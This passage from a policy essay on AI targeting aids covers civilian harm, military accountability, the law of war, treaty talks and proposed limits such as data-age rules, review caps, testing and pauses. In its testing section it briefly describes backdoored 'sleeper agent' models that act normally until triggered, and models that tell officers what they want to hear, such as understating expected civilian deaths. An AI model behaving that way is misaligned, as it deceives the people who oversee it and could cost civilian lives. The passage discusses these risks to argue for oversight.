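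The claim that targeting aids do more harm is still unproven in general. It is plausible for software that scores thousands of people for a staff that barely checks the results, but not for software that only warns people not to fire.

### Software that looks for civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski want militaries to build more of that second kind. They propose starting with four alerts:

- people entering the area around a target
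- changes since planners took the pictures they used to estimate civilian harm
- a mix-up in which the staff starts following a civilian vehicle in place of the original one
- protected symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent

Australia's armed forces have already tried the last of these in field experiments. The other proposals use techniques that existed in 2022, but Lewis and Ilachinski offer them as a first step and don't report how well they would work in combat. They base these proposals on known causes of harm, which is better than starting from whatever the software does well. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* traces more than 2,000 incidents to 12 pathways to civilian harm.

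An alert that the imagery had changed might not have saved the school at Minab, because the imagery reportedly used for that strike was recent enough to show the fence. The software would have needed an older image for comparison, or access to public sources. Journalists later used such sources to identify the school, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* notes.

Protective tools can also fail. An enemy can paint a red cross on an ammunition store. A crew may treat the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are there, when they are indoors or just outside the camera's view. An alert should therefore be able to stop a strike, but its absence should never count towards approving one.

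The larger obstacle is that militaries haven't asked for these tools. Lewis and Ilachinski observed no military trying to field a capability because it would protect civilians. A 2026 article in Just Security says that governments have spent heavily on intelligence about enemies while neglecting data on aid organisations, power networks and civilian harm. Even good protective software would have little to search without those data.

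The positive case is compatible with the argument for restriction, because a government could limit software that proposes people as targets and require software that looks for reasons to spare them. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that responsible use of AI depends on an institutional commitment to responsible warfighting, and that the Pentagon now lacks that commitment. This is a serious objection to relying on restrictions alone, since a ban on targeting aids would have prevented none of the mistakes in Kabul. It is also a reason not to give the same institution faster tools before it has fixed the process.

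### Responsibility, respect and moral agency

Some objections to targeting aids would remain even if the software made fewer mistakes than people. One is that opaque software may leave a "responsibility gap", where it would be unfair to blame anyone for a death. The operator couldn't have understood the output, the developer didn't choose the target, and the commander trusted a system that had passed its tests. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* warns that AI could also make investigations harder, because nobody may be able to trace how a system reached its result.

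Kahn replies that militaries already decide who answers for a ship that runs aground or a plane that crashes, and can write similar rules for software. But a person can fairly be held responsible for a strike only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse it. It would be unfair to blame an officer who signed for a strike with 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence.

Human decisions also leave gaps in responsibility. None of the records Khan obtained included a finding of wrongdoing, and *Mistakes in War* (2024), which cites Kabul among its examples, treats it as an open legal question whether killing a civilian by mistake is ever a crime. Software could make responsibility clearer if it recorded what each person saw and approved. Marijan wants outsiders to be able to review such records. The argument from responsibility therefore supports conditions on use, and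 a ban only on systems whose users have no real chance of judging the output.

Other critics object on behalf of the people targeted. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine decide whom to kill reduces a person to an object. Heyns was writing about autonomous weapons, but his argument also applies when an officer kills someone because of a score, since that person is killed for resembling others and nobody has considered whether he has done anything himself.

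Human attention does not guarantee respect. The staff in Kabul watched Ahmadi for eight hours and saw only a pattern that matched a threat. Armies have also long attacked soldiers as members of a group without considering each one individually, and the law allows it. The objection is most convincing for people in civilian clothes whose membership in such a group is a guess. It supports a ban on killing anyone based on a score alone, but it doesn't rule out using the score as a lead if somebody then weighs evidence about that particular person. The objection has little bearing on software that selects which bombs to use against bunkers.

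A separate concern is how targeting aids affect the people who decide. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish operators who never look at contrary evidence from those who see it and follow the machine anyway. They compare the first fault to negligence and find the second more troubling, because these operators have handed over a judgement that they had a duty to make. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) raises the wider concern that habitual use of such tools makes civilian harm seem normal.

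People are often right to defer to a better instrument, as Navy pilots do during a catapult launch. But a decision to kill also requires a value judgement, and an officer who accepts the software's count of trucks can still make that judgement.

Using the tools may weaken the judgement anyway, because people lose skills they don't practise. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a limited resource, which software could preserve by taking over routine work or exhaust by sending an officer hundreds of recommendations a day. Jovchevski and colleagues propose designs that slow the user down by prompting reflection or presenting reasons to doubt the recommendation. Armed forces could also require regular exercises without the software. Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend training and practical guidance for critical review, and suggest that binding rules may also be needed. These are all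 conditions on use, but the loss of skill does give governments a reason to impose them early, because once the experienced analysts retire, nobody will be left to teach the work.

### Who should have to prove what

With so little evidence, much depends on which side has to prove its case. Militaries have the records and choose whether to use the tools, while the people at risk have neither the information nor a say, which is a good reason to place the burden of proof on the military. Responsible Statecraft argues that states would welcome monitoring if their systems were as precise as the makers claim. Some states would still refuse in order to protect secrets, but they could show the results to independent investigators with security clearances. The law of war already puts some of the burden on attackers by requiring them to verify their targets.

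The main objection is that restricting these tools can also lead to deaths. If an alert could have saved seven children in Kabul, a ban that delayed it would have done so. Lewis and Ilachinski stress that the duty to take precautions may call for using AI as well as limiting it. The evidence required for a tool should therefore depend on what happens when it is wrong. Modest evidence is enough to try a tool that warns of civilians, because a false alarm only delays a strike. A military should have to produce much stronger evidence before using a tool that lists people to kill, since a false positive can end a life.

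Testing a targeting aid before adopting it is worth the delay if it saves more lives later than it gives up during the test. Suppose a tool is equally likely to save 20 lives a year or to cause 20 extra deaths. On average, neither adopting it at once nor banning it saves any lives. Testing it first and adopting it only if it helps saves an average of ten lives a year once the test is over. If the chance that it helps is 80 per cent, adopting it at once saves an average of 12 lives a year. A one-year test gives up those 12 lives but then saves an average of 16 a year, so it makes up the loss after three more years. A force could in theory learn as much by using the tool immediately, but only if it recorded when it used the tool and investigated who died.

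Officials often answer that an enemy won't wait. This deserves weight, because losing a war can also kill many civilians, and Kahn warns against adopting AI too slowly as well as too carelessly. But few enemies can catch up quickly. In the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Feldstein argues that a country needs surveillance networks, a supply of data and software for managing battles, not just a model it can download. A rival as well equipped as China is a more serious concern than most of the enemies the United States has recently bombed.

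Speed also matters much less for fixed buildings than for incoming missiles or launcher trucks. A faster enemy justifies automating defences and shortening scheduling, but not skipping a second check of a fixed building.

The fear in Kabul was reasonable because ISIS-K had just killed more than 180 people and was planning more attacks. But destroying Ahmadi's Corolla did nothing to stop them. By McKenzie's account, attackers fired rockets at the airport less than a day later from the compound where the staff had first seen the car.

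## Rules that exist and rules that have been proposed

No treaty deals specifically with targeting aids, but the law of war binds commanders whatever tools they use. Most of the newer rules and negotiations concern autonomous weapons, and software that only recommends a target to a person usually falls outside them.

### What the law asks of a commander

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, stresses that the duty to comply with that law falls on people, not on their systems. In a submission to the UN, the ICRC accepts that commanders may use decision-support systems, provided the output supports human decisions and doesn't hinder or replace them. It also accepts that well-designed systems may help avoid civilian harm.

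The duty of precaution requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify a target. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A commander who bombs a bus depot on a predictive score alone, when a drone could take a new picture within an hour, has skipped a feasible check. If launchers at the depot are firing at troops, waiting an hour may not be feasible.

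Software can also increase what the law requires of a commander. A commander who might reasonably skip a records search that takes an analyst two days would find it hard to justify skipping one that takes software ten seconds. A commander who has seen a warning that an entry is ten years old can't later claim not to have known its age.

Precaution also covers the timing of an attack and the choice of weapon, so it applies before anyone weighs proportionality. If a daytime strike would probably kill two civilians and a night strike would kill none, with the same military result, the daytime strike is unlawful even if two deaths would not be excessive.

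Proportionality sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. They often trace this approach to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he believed that Soviet forces were pursuing him. He was mistaken, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge concerning this destruction because it judged him on the facts as they had appeared to him.

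Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that targeting aids undermine this standard. The standard depends on a person weighing a particular situation, but the software turns parts of that judgement into numbers. A commander who sees an estimate of three deaths starts from that number and may adjust it too little, or not at all under time pressure. The decision can then look justified by the algorithm and still break the law.

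In one of Dorsey's examples, which predates modern AI, American forces set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was reportedly 30. The value determined who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful, but an officer who knows that the limit is 30 may come to see 29 as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

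Dorsey argues persuasively that a number can distort a judgement that is still formally a person's. It is less clear that AI makes this worse than the older tables and formulas did, and the Israeli experiments with military personnel found no automation bias. The reasonable commander standard can also adapt. A reasonable commander would ask how often a tool is right about targets of this kind, just as they would ask about an informant's record, and a commander who doesn't know has weak grounds for relying on the tool. Enforcing the standard is harder, because courts seldom see the score, the estimate or the record of who approved the strike.

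### Rules written for weapons

| Rule or statement | Is it binding? | Does it cover targeting aids? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes, on every party to a conflict | Yes, through the people who use them |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Only within the Pentagon, which can change or waive it | Not as separate software |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | No | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No, and the result may not be either | Not under the working definition |
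| Bills in the US Congress | Only if enacted | Some would |
| Reported understanding between Trump and Xi | No | Unclear |

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, spells out the duties of precaution and proportionality. The United States and Israel haven't joined it, so it doesn't bind them, but both accept that similar duties bind them as customary law.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement covers a weapon that finds and ranks targets for its operator, as Patriot does in manual mode, but not Maven, which does similar work without being a weapon. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, attributes the lack of scrutiny of such software to a flawed presumption that it preserves human judgment because it only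 shapes the decision. The paper recommends that the Pentagon extend the directive to cover it.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, expressly covers decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems, to train users against automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. The declaration fits targeting aids better than any other international text, but it provides for no inspections or penalties, so compliance is voluntary.

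The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. According to Dorsey, these talks have dealt only with autonomous weapons since 2013. The 2024 working definition describes a system that can both pick a target and engage it without human intervention. Lavender doesn't engage targets, so even a strict treaty with that definition would not cover it.

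An expert group had a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). The UN General Assembly called on states to complete those elements "with a view to future negotiations". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions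 and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

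Drafting an instrument is some progress from listing its elements. But the conference works by consensus, so any state can still block binding rules in 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue one outside the conference. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties.

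The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is far stricter about autonomous weapons than about targeting aids. Since 2015 it has urged states to agree limits on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2022). It wants to ban those that behave unpredictably and those that target people, and to restrict where, when and against what targets the rest can be used. In August 2026 its president and the UN Secretary-General warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

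For other military AI, the ICRC asks only that it support human decisions and not impair or replace them. If states adopted both proposals, they would ban a weapon that selects a man and attacks him by itself, but would have no specific rule against software that selects him for an officer who approves the strike 20 seconds later. The ICRC (2026) used broader terms before the Security Council on 24 November, when its president said that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control.

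States could bring targeting aids into the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or make no special arrangements for them. Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. Using the existing talks would save time at first, but it would reopen a definition that took years to draft and leave the same states with a veto. A separate process could focus on how people use the aids' recommendations. Before UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Human Rights Watch warned that the protection of civilians weakens when states substitute probabilities for legal assessments.

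### American decisions in 2026

In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. The military was still investigating the Minab strike at the time, as Brian Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In May, the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that the number of users had quadrupled and daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold. Stanley (2026) also described the tools as amplifying human judgement, but user numbers and data consumption don't show whether the tools do that.

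Several members of Congress want legal limits. The House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close the gap in Directive 3000.09, although the Pentagon would decide how strict the guidelines are. The bill was still before Congress in early December.

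In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The bill would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon and would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Not everyone in Congress sees a need for a new law. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a person takes part in every strike decision.

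Supporters of legislation distrust the Pentagon's own rules. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the department can reinterpret or waive its directives. But a statute doesn't guarantee compliance either. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun to shut down its programme for reducing civilian harm, which the law required it to keep.

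On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were probably speaking at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a House body that can publicise a problem but can't advance bills.

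A supplier can also set limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court. When the war with Iran began on 28 February, Claude was still part of Maven, and Hudson notes that Palantir then had to remove it.

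Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped Claude from ranking targets for a person to approve, so the dispute, like the treaty talks, mostly left out targeting aids. A company can set limits much faster than governments can agree on a treaty, but its limits bind only its own customers, and an army can switch to another supplier. The Pentagon also has a fair argument that elected officials should decide how armed forces fight, although that argument would be stronger if Congress had set the rules.

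In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to China's account, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

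In 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is clearer than the 2026 understanding, which covers far more decisions but defines none of them. A government could claim to honour the 2026 understanding by having an officer press a button for every target, however little the officer knew about the target.

### Bans and checks on target lists

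The case for a ban is strongest for software used to guess who belongs to an armed group. Guyot and Moyes (2026) go much further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36. They call on states to halt all AI target recommendations until international rules exist. They want those rules to keep AI from being the primary basis of life-and-death decisions and to let people refuse to have their personal data used in targeting.

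A complete halt would also stop software from pointing out a launcher truck in open desert, where the case against using it is weak. The right to refuse would be hard to use against a foreign intelligence agency that never asks for consent. Under a narrower ban on scoring people, an army would lose some leads on real fighters, but the ban would stop the practice most likely to put civilians on a target list.

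An army could get around such a ban by renaming the software. Israel described the system critics call Lavender as a database, and a search tool that lists "people with similar calling patterns" in order of similarity ranks people just as a score would. Lawmakers would therefore have to define the ban to cover any output that sorts people by how likely they are to be lawful targets. The United States would probably oppose a ban, since it prefers voluntary norms even for autonomous weapons.

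The House proposal to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source is a milder alternative that still allows scores to be used as leads. The earlier figures for Lavender illustrate how one independent human source could remove most of the wrong names. However, finding sources takes time and is dangerous, and some real targets would escape. An old database entry typed by a person would also count as a non-AI source, so the entry for the school at Minab might have passed. The rule would work better if the second source also had to be recent and independent of the first.

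A limit on the age of data would deal with that problem directly. The software would block any fixed target whose use nobody had confirmed within, say, the past 90 days. If a re-check takes an hour, a list of 1,000 targets would need about 4,100 hours of work a year, or two to three full-time analysts. A force with the resources to strike 1,000 targets in a day could easily staff this.

The easiest way to evade an age limit is to update the date without rechecking the building. Staff could also attach a new photograph and keep the old label. The age should therefore be counted from when a person last confirmed what the building is for. Commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed age warnings for expediency, and others would want an override in an emergency. A rule could allow one if a named officer records the reason and someone outside the command reviews it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include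 outdated data among the faults that can carry through to a strike, but don't propose an age limit.

### Limits on pace and civilian harm

Rules about review time are meant to keep people from approving targets faster than they can examine them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose requiring operators to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, and naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement. Reviewing 267 targets for ten minutes at each of four stages would take 178 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 22 people who did nothing else. That is about the size of the 20-person cell that the US Army celebrates.

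A reviewer can easily evade a fixed minimum review time by leaving the file open without reading it. Just Security warns that oversight becomes a formality if operators lose the expertise and confidence to question the software, and a longer minimum wouldn't give them either. A cap on the number of approvals is easier to audit. If each reviewer may approve at most 15 targets a day, 20 reviewers can approve 300, with about half an hour per target.

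A staff could get around a cap by bringing in untrained reviewers or by listing a dozen buildings as one target, so the rule would have to define "reviewer" and "target". It would also need an exception for incoming missiles and troops under attack. The main drawback is that fleeting targets may escape while awaiting review. Commanders who promote these tools for their speed have reason to object, but they would lose little by accepting a cap on fixed buildings.

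Shany and Shereshevsky propose stricter limits on civilian harm because thousands of lawful strikes can add up to enormous harm. Under their proposal, a strike that relies on decision-support software would have to meet a stricter proportionality standard than other strikes. This would prohibit some attacks that the law now permits, and the same attack could be lawful or unlawful depending on how the staff found the target. A staff might therefore choose a less accurate method to avoid the stricter standard.

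A stricter standard for each strike may also leave total civilian deaths too high. In the earlier example of 18,250 lawful strikes a year, about 900 civilians would still die if the standard halved the deaths per strike. To control the total, commanders would need a limit that tightens as deaths accumulate, or a monthly cap on deaths that triggers a review at a higher level.

Either kind of limit depends on honest estimates, because a staff can meet it on paper by forecasting fewer deaths or exaggerating the target's value. A monthly cap could also have the effect Dorsey fears if commanders treat it as an allowance to use up. It would be safer to count confirmed deaths as well as forecast ones, and to have the cap trigger a review without treating strikes below it as automatically lawful. A government could adopt this as policy without a treaty, but states that consider the existing law sufficient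 would probably resist making it a legal duty.

### Tests, error rates and pauses

Testing has the widest support of these proposals. States that endorsed the Political Declaration have promised it, and Congress has told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing before that framework is ready. They also want a mandatory legal review of each targeting aid as a "means or method of warfare". Additional Protocol I requires such a review for new weapons, means and methods, but states can avoid it by classifying a targeting aid as ordinary office software.

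Good tests are demanding. Even if a tool makes no errors in 300 representative cases, testers can be only about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. That might be enough for launcher trucks but not for a building that could hold 200 children. Testers would also have to match the terrain, weather and rarity of targets expected in war, and run a new test after each major update.

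A developer can get a flattering test result by choosing easy cases or a loose definition of a target. Some faults may not appear in any test. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. They also warn that a model may give officers the answers they want, for example by understating expected civilian deaths. Researchers have seen such faults in experiments with advanced models, but not in documented strikes. The possibility of these faults is still a reason to keep logs and go on checking a tool after it enters service.

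Publishing the error rates of targeting systems would let outsiders challenge exaggerated claims. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want lawmakers to question defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Error rates would be a good first topic. Armed forces can reasonably object that detailed results would show an enemy how to hide. A government could publish overall rates for each type of task and give the detailed results to security-cleared auditors, who should also choose the test cases.

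If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, Hudson's "civilian stop rule" would suspend the system in comparable missions until independent reviewers had examined the data and the approval process. The rule would also require the government to explain publicly what part the system played. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop new releases when a service fails too often. According to Hudson, the Red Cross has also recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality. The House defence bill contains no automatic pause.

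Pausing the use of targeting software during a war could get soldiers killed, and an enemy might fake evidence of a massacre to trigger a pause. A pause could also harm civilians if it switched off software that warns of people near a target. The rule should suspend the functions that propose targets and leave the protective alerts running. A short pause on proposing fixed targets would do the least harm, since people can still check those by hand.

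The Pentagon could avoid a pause by denying that the software was used, as long as it has no record of which strikes used AI. It could also keep an inquiry open for months, as happened after Minab. A workable rule would require a log of the software's use in every strike, start the pause when investigators find the evidence credible, and keep it in force until the independent review is public. A command that wanted its software back would then have a reason to finish the inquiry quickly.
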